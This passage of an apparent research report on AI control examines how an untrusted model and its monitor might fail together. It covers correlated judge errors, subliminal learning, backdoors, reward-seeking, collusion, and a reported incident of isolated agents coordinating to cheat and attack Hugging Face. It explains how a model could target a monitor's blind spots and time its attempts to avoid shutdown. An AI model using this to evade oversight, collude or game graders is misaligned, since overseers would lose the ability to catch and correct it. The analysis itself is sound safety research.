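Hossain and colleagues repeated the comparison on a dataset of human preferences about safety. Their averages imply a correlation of about 0.16 between strong and weak judges. A weak judge would then miss about 46% of a strong judge's errors, while another strong judge would miss about 60%. Strong and weak judges both disagreed with the human labels on about a third of the pairs, so the stronger judges had little advantage here.

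Choosing the members of a panel more carefully also helps. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced at most two of them. The best replacements raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of its diversity by 25% to 56%. The removed judges ranked in the top six for accuracy and the new ones ranked 15th or lower, but the change helped because the strongest judges' verdicts were partly redundant. Finding such replacements requires a set of questions with trusted answers.

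Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to identify pairs of models whose errors are less correlated without testing them on the task. They measured how much one model's text helps a compression program shorten another's, after allowing for which characters each model uses. Pairs that were less similar by this measure shared fewer errors on ten separate benchmarks. The chance-corrected rate of identical errors was 0.086 for the least similar fifth of pairs and 0.167 for the most similar fifth. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers didn't predict shared errors. The effect was modest, and even the least similar pairs made more identical errors than expected by chance.

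Another approach is to make the models work in different ways. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate each programming task into two precise specifications, either both in the same formal language or in two deliberately different ones. When both specifications were wrong, they shared the same error 25.2% of the time with one language and 21.9% with two on one set of tasks, and 10.1% and 5.7% of the time on another.

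Asking a different model is still better than asking the same one again. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared repeated answers from one model with answers from six models of similar accuracy. The correlation was 0.80 for the repeated answers and 0.42 for the different models. With three answers in each vote, mixing models raised accuracy by about 2.7 percentage points over repeating one model.

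### From common errors to rare ones

A safety argument requires knowing how often an untrusted model and its monitor fail together when failures are rare. If each fails on one demand in a thousand, the joint-failure formula with Kohli's average correlation of 0.391 gives one joint failure in about 2,600 demands, compared with one in a million if the failures were independent. The monitor would then miss 39% of the untrusted model's dangerous outputs.

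Both would fail on about one demand in 1,800 using the 0.56 found for strong judges, or about one in 4,800 using the 0.206 found for weaker ones. On these figures, adding the monitor would make the system only about two to five times safer.

This extrapolation is weak because it takes a correlation from judges that were often wrong and applies it to components that almost never fail, for which the correlation may be different. A common alternative in statistics is to assume that each model has a hidden score for how badly it handles a question, and that it fails when the score passes some threshold. As failures become rarer, the threshold becomes more extreme and the correlation between failures falls, even if the correlation between the hidden scores stays the same.

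Kohli's judges were wrong on about 32% of items, and a hidden correlation of 0.59 reproduces their average φ of 0.391. If the hidden correlation stays fixed while the threshold is moved so that each model fails once in a thousand demands, the monitor misses about 9% of dangerous outputs, compared with 39% if φ stays fixed. Both assumptions fit Kohli's average equally well, but they give miss rates that differ by a factor of four, and a developer would need to know the miss rate.

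The more optimistic assumption seems to underestimate how often many models fail on the same problem. Chen tested it on 67 models answering 330 open-ended mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while the hidden-score calculation predicted 2.1%. Chen shows that the error rates of two models and the correlation between them are enough to work out how often both fail together, but pairwise correlations are not enough for three or more models. So a developer who adds a second and third monitor has to measure how often the whole group fails together.

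The format of the question also affects how often models fail together. Chen gave models a set of graduate-level science questions in two forms. In the multiple-choice version, at least one model got each question right. When Chen asked 79 of the same questions without the options, there were 10 (12.7%) that every model got wrong. With only a few options, some model will usually pick the right one, if only by luck. Writing code or running commands is much more like the open-ended version, so the multiple-choice studies may understate how often models fail together on those tasks.

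*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on outputs that are both rarer and harmful. Seven models from three families replied to 6,000 prompts, and an AI judge labelled 3.66% of the replies as harmful. At least one model gave a harmful reply to 509 of the prompts. For 159 of those, only one model did, and for 18, all seven did.

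Mishra and colleagues emphasise how much the models differed, since so few prompts drew harmful replies from all seven. But their counts also imply that the failures were correlated. When one model gave a harmful reply to a prompt, another model chosen at random must also have given a harmful reply to it 46% to 60% of the time. That is at least twelve times the overall rate, and corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.44 to 0.58.

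About half of the prompts were harmless, which makes shared failures look more surprising than they are. If all the harmful replies came from the malicious prompts, the overall rate of harmful replies to those prompts was about 7%. On that assumption, the models still failed together at least six times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, and the correlation barely changes. Three of the seven models belonged to the Gemma family, and on 43 prompts all three failed while the other four gave safe replies.

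These failures are still far more common than one in a thousand. They also show only how often a second model would have produced something harmful itself, not how often it would have failed to block the first model's reply. Mishra and colleagues didn't ask their seven models to check one another, and a model that people can talk into giving dangerous instructions might still recognise them in another model's reply.

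## How do shared training data and shared origins link two models?

When two AI models make the same mistakes, most of the likely causes lie in how developers trained them. Developers may have trained both models on the same web text, or trained one on the other's outputs. Both models may have started from the same weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Developers may also have rewarded both models in the same way, or trained both to follow the same written rules.

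### The same web text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. Companies collect this text separately, but from the same web. If thousands of sites have copied a popular tutorial that shows an insecure way to store passwords, an untrusted model will tend to write that code, and a monitor from another company will tend to miss the flaw. The coding agents that tested for the wrong circle may have picked up their mistake this way, although that experiment didn't trace the mistake to its source.

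Pretraining may pass on a susceptibility to misalignment as well as mistaken beliefs. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) describes emergent misalignment. Researchers fine-tuned language models (trained finished models a little further) on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and the models then behaved badly on unrelated subjects too. Later work linked this to internal representations of "evil" characters that the models had formed during pretraining. Two models pretrained on the same stories could both contain such representations, so the same careless fine-tuning might make both behave badly.

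Deliberately corrupted text could be worse. Dung and Mai also describe an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training failed to remove a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its prompt contains a certain trigger. If somebody planted text on the web that gave an untrusted model and its monitor the same backdoor, a trigger in the task would usually reach both, because the monitor usually reads the task as well as the untrusted model's output. Both models could pass any number of ordinary tests and still fail on the same task.

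### One model trained on another's outputs

Developers often train a small model on a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation. A monitor made this way would copy the larger model's visible mistakes, whatever weights it started from. If the larger model's worked solutions use the wrong circle, the monitor will learn to treat that method as correct. A careful developer could find such errors and remove them from the training data.

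That would not protect against subliminal learning, in which a trait passes between models through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the same design:

1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
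2. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
3. They fine-tuned a "student" on these lists. The student started as the same model as the teacher, but never saw the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. That share rose to as much as 50.4% after Nief and colleagues trained the model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, keeping Qwen's default instructions in both training and testing.

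A person couldn't find the signal by reading the replies. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that paraphrasing destroys it, and that shuffling the numbers within each reply does too, so it can't depend only on how often each number appears. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the effect depends on the few positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens (the small pieces of text a model writes one at a time). The effect mostly disappears if the student doesn't learn from those positions.

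The effect also requires the student and teacher to share a base model, the pretrained model from which developers make finished ones. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* gives a plausible reason. The teacher's preference for wolves slightly changes which numbers it generates, in a way that depends on accidental details of its weights. A student with the same starting weights has the same accidental link between wolves and numbers, so training on the teacher's numbers also pushes it towards wolves. A student with different starting weights lacks that link, so the same training doesn't have this effect.

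### How much subliminal learning matters

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It appeared only when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, and not when they trained all the weights. It was weak or absent if the add-on was too small or too large. They found no effect for dolphins, and none with a Llama model.

It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The prompts in these tests gave only the model's name and maker and described it as a helpful assistant. The table shows how often students of the wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves. The add-on was the same size in every case.

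| System prompt in fine-tuning | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

In every column, the highest figure is for students whose fine-tuning used the same prompt as the test. Accidental transfer is therefore less likely to matter in practice, but also easier to overlook. A developer who fine-tuned a monitor under one prompt and tested it under another could miss a trait that appeared in almost every answer under the first prompt.

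Subliminal learning may not be entirely an artefact of LoRA. Cloud and colleagues found strong, consistent effects when they fine-tuned OpenAI's models through the company's own service, but OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found transfer in a different setup. The teacher favoured a particular token, and the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for all tokens except that one on meaningless prompts. Afterwards the student gave the favoured token an average probability of 0.51 on neutral prompts in one family of models and 0.62 in another. Probabilities carry much more information than finished text, and a company that owns both models can easily train one on the other's probabilities. A monitor distilled in-house is therefore probably the most exposed to this kind of transfer.

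Experiments in which a student model picks up its teacher's favourite animal are weak evidence that a monitor would pick up a blind spot in checking code. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that these experiments can't distinguish a student that prefers owls from one in which the concept of owls is merely active. But it also reports that other studies have passed on backdoors and abilities. Testing the monitor only for the teacher's known flaws isn't enough, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also acquire traits related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own traits.

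Nief and colleagues warn that subliminal learning also gives attackers a way to corrupt a model with fairly little data. In their experiments, 10,000 lists of numbers were enough, and a filter that looks for suspicious content would have found only numbers. The same number of lists hidden on the web might not have the same effect, because they would be mixed with far more text in pretraining than in fine-tuning.

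### A common base model

Two models built from the same base model start with the same errors and gaps in knowledge, even if neither has seen the other's outputs. If the base model never learned that a certain command also deletes backups, the untrusted model may run the command and the monitor may allow it, unless later training corrected one of them. If developers fine-tune both models on data that carries a hidden signal from that base model, both can pick up the signal.

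Later training can still make such models behave very differently. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained one small Qwen model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order. The model scored its own answers from 0 to 9, and those scores served as the reward. The 60 resulting models all differed somewhat. Some claimed to have feelings, one kind professed loyalty to the Party, and another kind wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense.

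Zhong calls this a toy project, and it is weak evidence of independence. The model's scoring could change during training, so each run could in effect end up with a different reward. Even two models with very different personalities might make the same mistakes about backups.

### The same rewards

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores its answers, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Two models built on unrelated base models can learn the same flaw if developers train them with the same kind of reward.

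Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how a reward can spread a trait that it doesn't target. For each possible answer, let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies its probability. Let s be 1 if the answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

change in the trait's frequency = covariance of ω and s

Suppose 20% of a model's answers repeat what the user suggested. Those answers happen to score well, so a training step multiplies their probability by 1.4 and the probability of the others by 0.9. The share of answers that repeat the suggestion rises to 28%, although nobody rewarded repetition itself. Biologists know this relationship as the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average value of a trait.

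To test this, Soubki and colleagues trained a very small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint that another person had suggested a certain answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each run used only 1,600 questions, and the share of hints that were right varied between runs from 10% to 90%. They then gave the model new questions with wrong hints and checked whether changing the hint changed the answer. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

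The model probably learned to copy the hint because it was bad at arithmetic, and the hint was right half the time, while guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. A model better at arithmetic would benefit less from learning to copy it.

If an untrusted model and its monitor had the same habit, they would fail together. Suppose a user wrongly says that a database has been backed up. The untrusted model believes the user and deletes the database. The monitor reads the same conversation, also believes the claim and approves the deletion. A monitor from a different company wouldn't help if that company had also trained its model with rewards that favoured believing the user.

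### Strategies that work on every task

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a mathematical account of why traits spread in reinforcement learning. Van der Weij and colleagues predict that if developers use a fixed amount of computing on more varied tasks, training will favour strategies that work across tasks. One of these is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that.

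An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, explored the reasoning with a toy model. For example, if 1,000 attempts are split among ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets practiced on about 100 attempts. With a hundred kinds, that falls to about ten. Working out what the grader rewards can be practiced on all 1,000 attempts in both cases, so variety favors this strategy.

In the toy model, varied training favours reward-seeking if reward-seeking initially scores better on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the more direct skills do. The post's author calls some of the assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task directly never helps with reward-seeking on it. A reader added that arithmetic also works across many tasks and isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore favour ordinary competence as well.

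Experimental evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning makes models seek reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect, so this kind of training evidently doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

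The prediction concerns single models, but it also implies that varied training could make two models more alike, which is a worry if one monitors the other. Two models could easily learn different tricks for a particular task, since there may be many, but far fewer strategies work on nearly every task. For instance, if graders mostly checked whether a program passed its tests, an untrusted model might learn to write code that passed them and broke something else. A monitor rewarded for agreeing with the same graders might learn to approve any code that passed. However, if reward-seeking grows with training, as it did in o3, a weak monitor with little reinforcement learning might be less prone to it.

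### The same rules and the same judges

Developers also write rules for how their models should behave. In one common training method, an AI evaluator scores a model's answers against these rules, and the scores become the reward. Suppose the rules forbid deleting a customer's files but don't mention changing who can read them. The untrusted model might fix a sharing problem by making a private folder public, and a monitor that learned from the same rules might not flag this because the rules don't cover it. The obvious remedy is to base the monitor's instructions on an analysis of what could go wrong instead of on the rules used to train the untrusted model.

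The evaluator can also link the two models. Dung and Mai note that this method has worked even when the evaluator and the model in training came from the same starting point. Training pushes the model towards answers the evaluator approves of, including bad ones it approves by mistake. If the developer later uses that evaluator or a close relative as the monitor, training has in effect taught the untrusted model to get past it, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

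Even without such practice, a related monitor may be too lenient, given the tendency of AI judges to overrate models similar to themselves.

### Whether a different training method helps

If shared rewards and rules are a problem, developers could train the monitor to behave well by a different method. Dung and Mai examined how much this would help in a paper presented at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They checked seven AI safety methods against seven conditions under which a method might fail.

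Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into current practice. They use feedback from people, feedback from an AI, or the answers of a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three could fail under the same five conditions:

- AI abilities become extremely advanced or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be safe.
- Something sets off emergent misalignment.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.
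- Models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways.

The two methods that use an AI supervisor could also fail if the AI systems colluded. So training the untrusted model on feedback from people and the monitor on feedback from an AI would not remove any of the five conditions they share. If judging were as hard as producing, the monitor would have been trained on poor feedback and would also be less reliable at its own job of judging.

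Other combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers alter the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. Dung and Mai's table lists only one failure condition that the two share, dangerous generalisation. But debate is relatively expensive, and Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general system that uses it.

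Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by reasoning, and describe them as exploratory and uncertain. Two methods that share a condition for failure may still fail at different times. The students who compared cosines instead of angles all made the same mistake, but their programs rarely failed on the same input. The table is best used as a list of common causes to investigate, which is the first step of a dependent failure analysis. It doesn't cover monitoring, which Dung and Mai consider a promising extra layer because it is very different from the methods in the table. The difference is smaller when the monitor is itself a language model that one of those methods has made safe.

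### A monitor from the same family

Most of these links are stronger when both models come from one company, but the easiest monitors for a company to obtain are the smaller and older models it already has. It knows what data they learned from, can inspect their weights and may have watched them in use for years, which helps it judge whether they would cause harm on purpose. It knows much less about another company's model. Using such a model also doesn't guarantee a different origin, as the Google and Writer models with nearly identical wrong answers suggest.

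As a compromise, a company could train a small monitor from new starting weights on its own data. The company could still vouch for this monitor, which would no longer share a base with the untrusted model. A shared base is the main condition for subliminal learning. The two models would still have web text, rewards and rules in common unless the company changed those too, and training a new monitor would cost more than reusing an existing model.

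As a made-up example, suppose a monitor from the same family misses 40% of dangerous outputs by accident and has a 1% chance of being willing to let all of them through on purpose. Its average miss rate is then 40.6%. An outside monitor that misses 30% by accident and has a 10% chance of being willing would have a lower average miss rate, 37%. The outside monitor would remain better until its chance of being willing passed about 15%.

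However, 1% is probably too low for the cases that matter most, where the untrusted model has learned to cause harm on purpose. In those cases, a related monitor with similar training is more likely to have learned it too. If the chance were 20%, the related monitor's average miss rate would rise to 52%.

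## What changes if the untrusted model fails on purpose or the two models collude?

So far, the standards and formulas have treated failures as unintended. Premise 4 of the argument also requires the monitor to keep working even if the untrusted model causes harm on purpose, and not to help it do so.

Here, a model fails "on purpose", with or without malice, if its dangerous outputs occur mainly where the monitor would miss them and this is not a coincidence. A model might work out where the monitor is weak and act on it. Training could also produce this pattern without any plan, if it rewarded outputs whose flaws a similar evaluator had overlooked. Both causes have the same effect on the mathematics.

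### Why the two-channel bound stops working

Littlewood and Rushby's bound, pfd(A) × pnp(B), assumes that the complex component, A, is equally likely to fail whether or not the simple component, B, has a flaw. This assumption is false if A can find and exploit a flaw in B.

Suppose again that pfd(A) is 0.001 and pnp(B) is 1%, which gives a bound of 1 in 100,000. Without the premise, the bound is pnp(B) multiplied by the chance that A fails given that B is flawed. If A fails whenever B is flawed, that chance is 1 instead of 0.001, so the bound equals pnp(B), or 1 in 100, which is a thousand times higher.

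The pfd(A) measured in tests, one failure in a thousand demands, can't be used as an upper limit on how often both models fail together. They can't fail together more often than A fails, but a model that chooses when to fail could behave well in every test and fail much more often afterwards.

Littlewood and Rushby also derive the bound in the other direction, from the premise that a failure of A is no evidence of whether B is flawed. This premise is false if A misbehaves only after finding a flaw in B, because A's failure then proves that B is flawed. Their assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does is conservative for accidental failures, since a monitor with one flaw would still catch most of A's errors, but it is accurate for a model that targets the flaw.

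The value of pnp(B) may have to rise too. A hostile component can produce inputs that would never occur in ordinary use, so a monitor that would otherwise be perfect may have a flaw that only those inputs trigger. A simple cut-off circuit might still have a low pnp(B).

### From the average miss rate to the worst

An AI monitor that has ever missed a dangerous output does not improve the two-channel bound, so its miss rate is what matters. Developers would normally measure this as an average over a collection of dangerous outputs, which works for accidents if the collection has the same mix as the real failures, but not if the untrusted model controls the mix. The figures below, for two monitors, are made up.

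| Kind of dangerous output | Share of accidental failures | Monitor 1 misses | Monitor 2 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | 60% | 1% | 15% |
| Sending data to the wrong place | 25% | 2% | 15% |
| Changing access rights | 13% | 10% | 15% |
| Errors in long code changes | 2% | 60% | 15% |
| **Average for accidents** | | **3.6%** | **15%** |
| **Worst kind** | | **60%** | **15%** |

If the untrusted model accidentally produces something dangerous on one task in a thousand, then in a million tasks Monitor 1 misses 36 of the 1,000 dangerous outputs and Monitor 2 misses 150. If the model fails on purpose and knows where each monitor is weakest, Monitor 1 misses 60% of its attempts and Monitor 2 misses 15%. A developer who compared only the averages would choose Monitor 1, even though it misses four times as many deliberate attempts as Monitor 2.

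The model may lack information about where the monitor is weak. If it picked one of the four kinds at random, Monitor 1 would miss about 18% of its attempts, which is still five times the average for accidents. But to claim the 18% figure, a developer would need evidence that the model can't distinguish the kinds, which is hard to get for a model more capable than its monitor.

Even 60% may underestimate the miss rate, since it is an average over all long code changes. The monitor may miss nearly all errors in some changes and few in others, and a model that could tell which was which would get more than 60% of its errors past the monitor. Testing can only give a lower bound on the worst-case miss rate, because testers can't try everything the model could produce.

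### How security engineers reason about attackers

Security engineers must assume that someone is looking for weaknesses. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) examines how much of the reliability theory still applies when failures are deliberate.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability applies to deliberate attacks, which many security specialists had doubted because attackers know what they are doing. They reply that "deliberate" describes how a failure comes about, and that the owner of a system still can't predict when the next successful attack will happen. The attacker is also uncertain about the system. For rare attacks by a determined opponent, however, the probabilities mostly express someone's judgement, because there are few past cases to count.

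Their example of the internet's root name servers shows that the value of redundancy depends on the threat. The service had 13 of these servers and was designed to survive as long as one of them worked. Floods and hardware faults at different sites are almost independent, so 13 servers give excellent protection against them. An attacker who has to guess a different password for each server needs about 13 times the effort. But if all the servers run software with the same flaw, attacking 13 takes hardly more effort than attacking one. If an attacker can corrupt the whole set by taking over a single server, having 13 makes the service less secure, because the attacker has 13 places to try.

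An untrusted model and a monitor built from the same base model are likely to share blind spots, as servers running the same software share its bugs, so anything the untrusted model discovers about its own blind spots probably applies to the monitor.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered how to choose a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that look for signs of an attack on a network. The two detectors with the best average scores may not be the best pair, because they may miss the same attacks. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack and under different conditions, such as heavy network traffic, because attackers choose which attacks to use. At the time, most published tests reported only averages.

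The same advice applies to the two monitors in the table. If both check every output, and their misses are independent within each kind, the pair misses 60% × 15%, or 9%, of errors in long code changes, which is still the kind with the highest miss rate. Adding a second monitor with the same weak spot as Monitor 1 could leave the highest miss rate close to 60%, even if the second monitor's average miss rate were very low.

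Some safety engineers combine the two fields in a security-informed safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In a security-informed one, engineers also check whether somebody could deliberately make each claim false. The claim "the circuit receives the correct speed", about the circuit that stops a car function from switching on while the car is moving, becomes "the circuit receives the correct speed even if the microcontroller interferes". Premise 3 of the argument, that the two models fail independently enough, would likewise have to hold even when the untrusted model is trying to make it false.

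### Collusion as a dependent failure

Collusion means that the untrusted model and the monitor act together against the safety requirement, with or without communicating. It differs from the untrusted model exploiting the monitor's mistakes, which requires no help from the monitor. In functional safety terms, collusion is a dependent failure, and it can happen in three ways.

| Route | What happens | Kind of dependent failure |
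|---|---|---|
| Communication | One model passes the other a message, and the other then helps | Cascading, or common-cause if both receive the message from elsewhere |
| Coordination without communication | Similar training leads both to act against the requirement in the same situation | Common-cause |
| Influence on judgement | The monitor reads the untrusted model's output and comes to share its view | Cascading |

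Each route needs a different defence. Engineers can look for communication channels and close them, much as they would give two controllers separate power supplies. Closing channels doesn't prevent coordination without communication, because its cause is already in both models before they run. Only a monitor with a different origin would help with that. Influence is the hardest to prevent, because the monitor has to read the output it checks. A monitor can be influenced this way even if it has no tendency to cause harm, so trusting it in the usual sense doesn't rule this out.

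In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, collusion belongs in C, the term for shared problems. If an assessor put the chance of collusion at 1%, C would be a thousand times the British nuclear limit, and a more accurate monitor wouldn't reduce it. It is hard to see what evidence could justify a figure anywhere near that limit for two language models.

### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from each other. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated the agents' behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about how to cheat on the test. About 700 went on to attack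 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated, but the evidence that they were was weaker than anyone realised. The agents ran in separate environments, but they all used a service that was not designed to keep its users apart. A dependent failure analysis is meant to catch this kind of problem.

These agents were very different from an untrusted model and its monitor. About 95% were copies of one internal research model, and none was assigned to check another. They also had a shared reason to cooperate, because many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the full report that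 the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and mostly wanted to fool the automated scorer.

A monitor that reads one output and returns one verdict has far fewer opportunities to communicate than these agents had. But a monitor closely related to the untrusted model may need very little communication to cooperate with it. The agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context, and METR thinks this may be because they were the same or similar AIs working on similar tasks.

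The investigation involved too much material for people to read, so METR had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol review it. About 5% of the agents in the attack were based on the same model. The reviewers often adopted the view of the agent whose record they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change with a harmless-sounding description, and the reviewer's account didn't make clear that the change was malicious. Another reviewer thought this account might have made the change sound too worrying, because other agents had approved it.

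This is the part of the incident closest to a monitoring failure. METR saw no specific sign that the reviewers were lying, though it couldn't rule this out, and influence is enough to explain their errors. Nobody can calculate a miss rate from these errors, because METR doesn't report how often they occurred and because it asked the reviewers to analyse very long records, not to approve or block single actions.

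The incident also shows that a deliberate attempt can fall far short of the worst case. Within hours, the agents had a general way to cheat that would have earned them full marks. They didn't use it because they believed the scorer would read their records to check how they had reached each answer, and they spent days trying to get around this nonexistent check. A safety argument can't rely on such mistakes, but they are a reason to treat the worst-case miss rate as an upper limit rather than a forecast.

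### How cheating spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how agents influence each other in 17 controlled experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming task in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to pass that test, and to explain the problem if they couldn't finish the task. Some agents could open a record of their teammates' work.

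Vaid ran most of the experiments on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. When agents saw a record of a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

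The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The agents were copying one another's work, which a monitor doesn't do. But one experiment included a reviewer, based on the same model as the agents, that read each submission and accepted or rejected it. The reviewer accepted only 1 of 172 cheats. This is good evidence that a monitor can share a model with the agents it checks and still catch their cheating, at least when the cheating is fairly easy to see in the code and nobody has tried to get it past a reviewer.

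However, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, although it was nearly always labeled "rejected". Blocking a dangerous output prevents that output from doing harm, but if other copies of the untrusted model can still read it, the monitor may face more attempts of the same kind. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

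The influence mostly disappeared when an agent started fresh. In one experiment, agents started a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This suggests that a monitor should start each check with no memory of earlier checks and no access to their verdicts, though Vaid didn't test this on monitors.

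### The case that collusion is avoidable

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that developers can arrange AI systems so that collusion is very unlikely, even if the systems are far more capable than people and nobody trusts any of them. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later essay that adapts the argument, lists six conditions that make collusion easier and their opposites, which make it harder. The last column of the table applies them to an untrusted model and its monitor.

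| | Makes collusion easier | Makes it harder | Untrusted model and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Two |
| If one refuses | Collusion still works | Collusion fails | Fails if the monitor refuses |
| Similarity | Shared history and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Often from the same company |
| Communication | Free | Narrow channels | The monitor must read the output, but little needs to flow back |
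| Decisions | Repeated and visible | Single, with little visible | Many checks, though each can start afresh |
| Knowledge of these conditions | Shared | Not shared | Developers can limit it |

Drexler's main example is a large group of question-answering systems. Several compete to propose answers while others look for faults, and any one of these critics could expose a deception. An untrusted model paired with a monitor has only one critic, so the pair loses much of that protection. It still meets the second condition, because the untrusted model can't succeed through collusion unless the monitor takes part. Developers can choose to meet most of the other conditions, although a monitor with a different history costs more or is harder to trust.

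Although the July incident involved many agents, it fits Drexler's account fairly well, because nearly all of them were copies of one model, they could communicate freely, and they worked together for days. The LessWrong discussion of the investigation quotes one agent that judged the attack malicious and decided not to take part, but its refusal couldn't stop the others, and the attack went ahead. So a large number of agents gives little protection if the other conditions favour collusion.

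A refusal to collude matters more if the system that refuses can also stop the others. According to the technology site tbreak, about 24% of the agents in a Google DeepMind study of AI research teams acted as whistleblowers when cheating spread. They checked fake results, warned other agents and filed complaints, but they could not stop the cheating, whereas a monitor that can block outputs could do so with a single refusal.

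Critics of Drexler's view argue that sufficiently capable systems might cooperate without communicating, if each could predict how the other would reason and both would gain from it. Controlling communication channels would then achieve little. This objection is strongest for two very capable systems. It is weaker when one system is a trusted monitor, because a small model probably can't predict a much more capable one. The monitor's weakness therefore gives some protection against collusion, but none against a capable model that predicts the monitor's mistakes.

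### Whether one detection is enough

Monitoring may also limit the damage from a model that fails on purpose, even if the monitor misses many attempts. If developers stop using the model as soon as the monitor catches one attempt, the model has to avoid detection every time to keep causing harm.

Suppose Monitor 1 misses 60% of the attempts the untrusted model chooses to make, and that these misses are independent. The chance that every attempt gets through is 60% for one attempt, about 8% for five, and 0.6% for ten. So a shutdown rule gives strong protection against harm that takes many separate steps, each of which the monitor could catch, but adds no protection against harm that takes only one.

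It is again doubtful that the monitor's misses are independent. If the monitor has a consistent blind spot, an attempt that got through once will probably get through again, and ten misses in a row could be almost as likely as one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that intruders who find a hole may exploit it intensively until somebody fixes it.

A model that tried to avoid being shut down would also make fewer attempts. If being caught were nine times as bad for the model as succeeding was good, it would act only when it thought it had at least a 90% chance of success. This would greatly reduce the number of attempts but raise the share that the monitor missed, to at least 90% if the model's estimates were accurate. A developer who counted only detected attempts would see a low number and could be falsely reassured.

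Developers also have to recognise a deliberate failure when the monitor catches one. A model that makes a dangerous accidental mistake on one task in a thousand will make about a thousand of them in a million tasks. One deliberate failure among those could easily be mistaken for another bug, and no company would retire a useful model after every bug.

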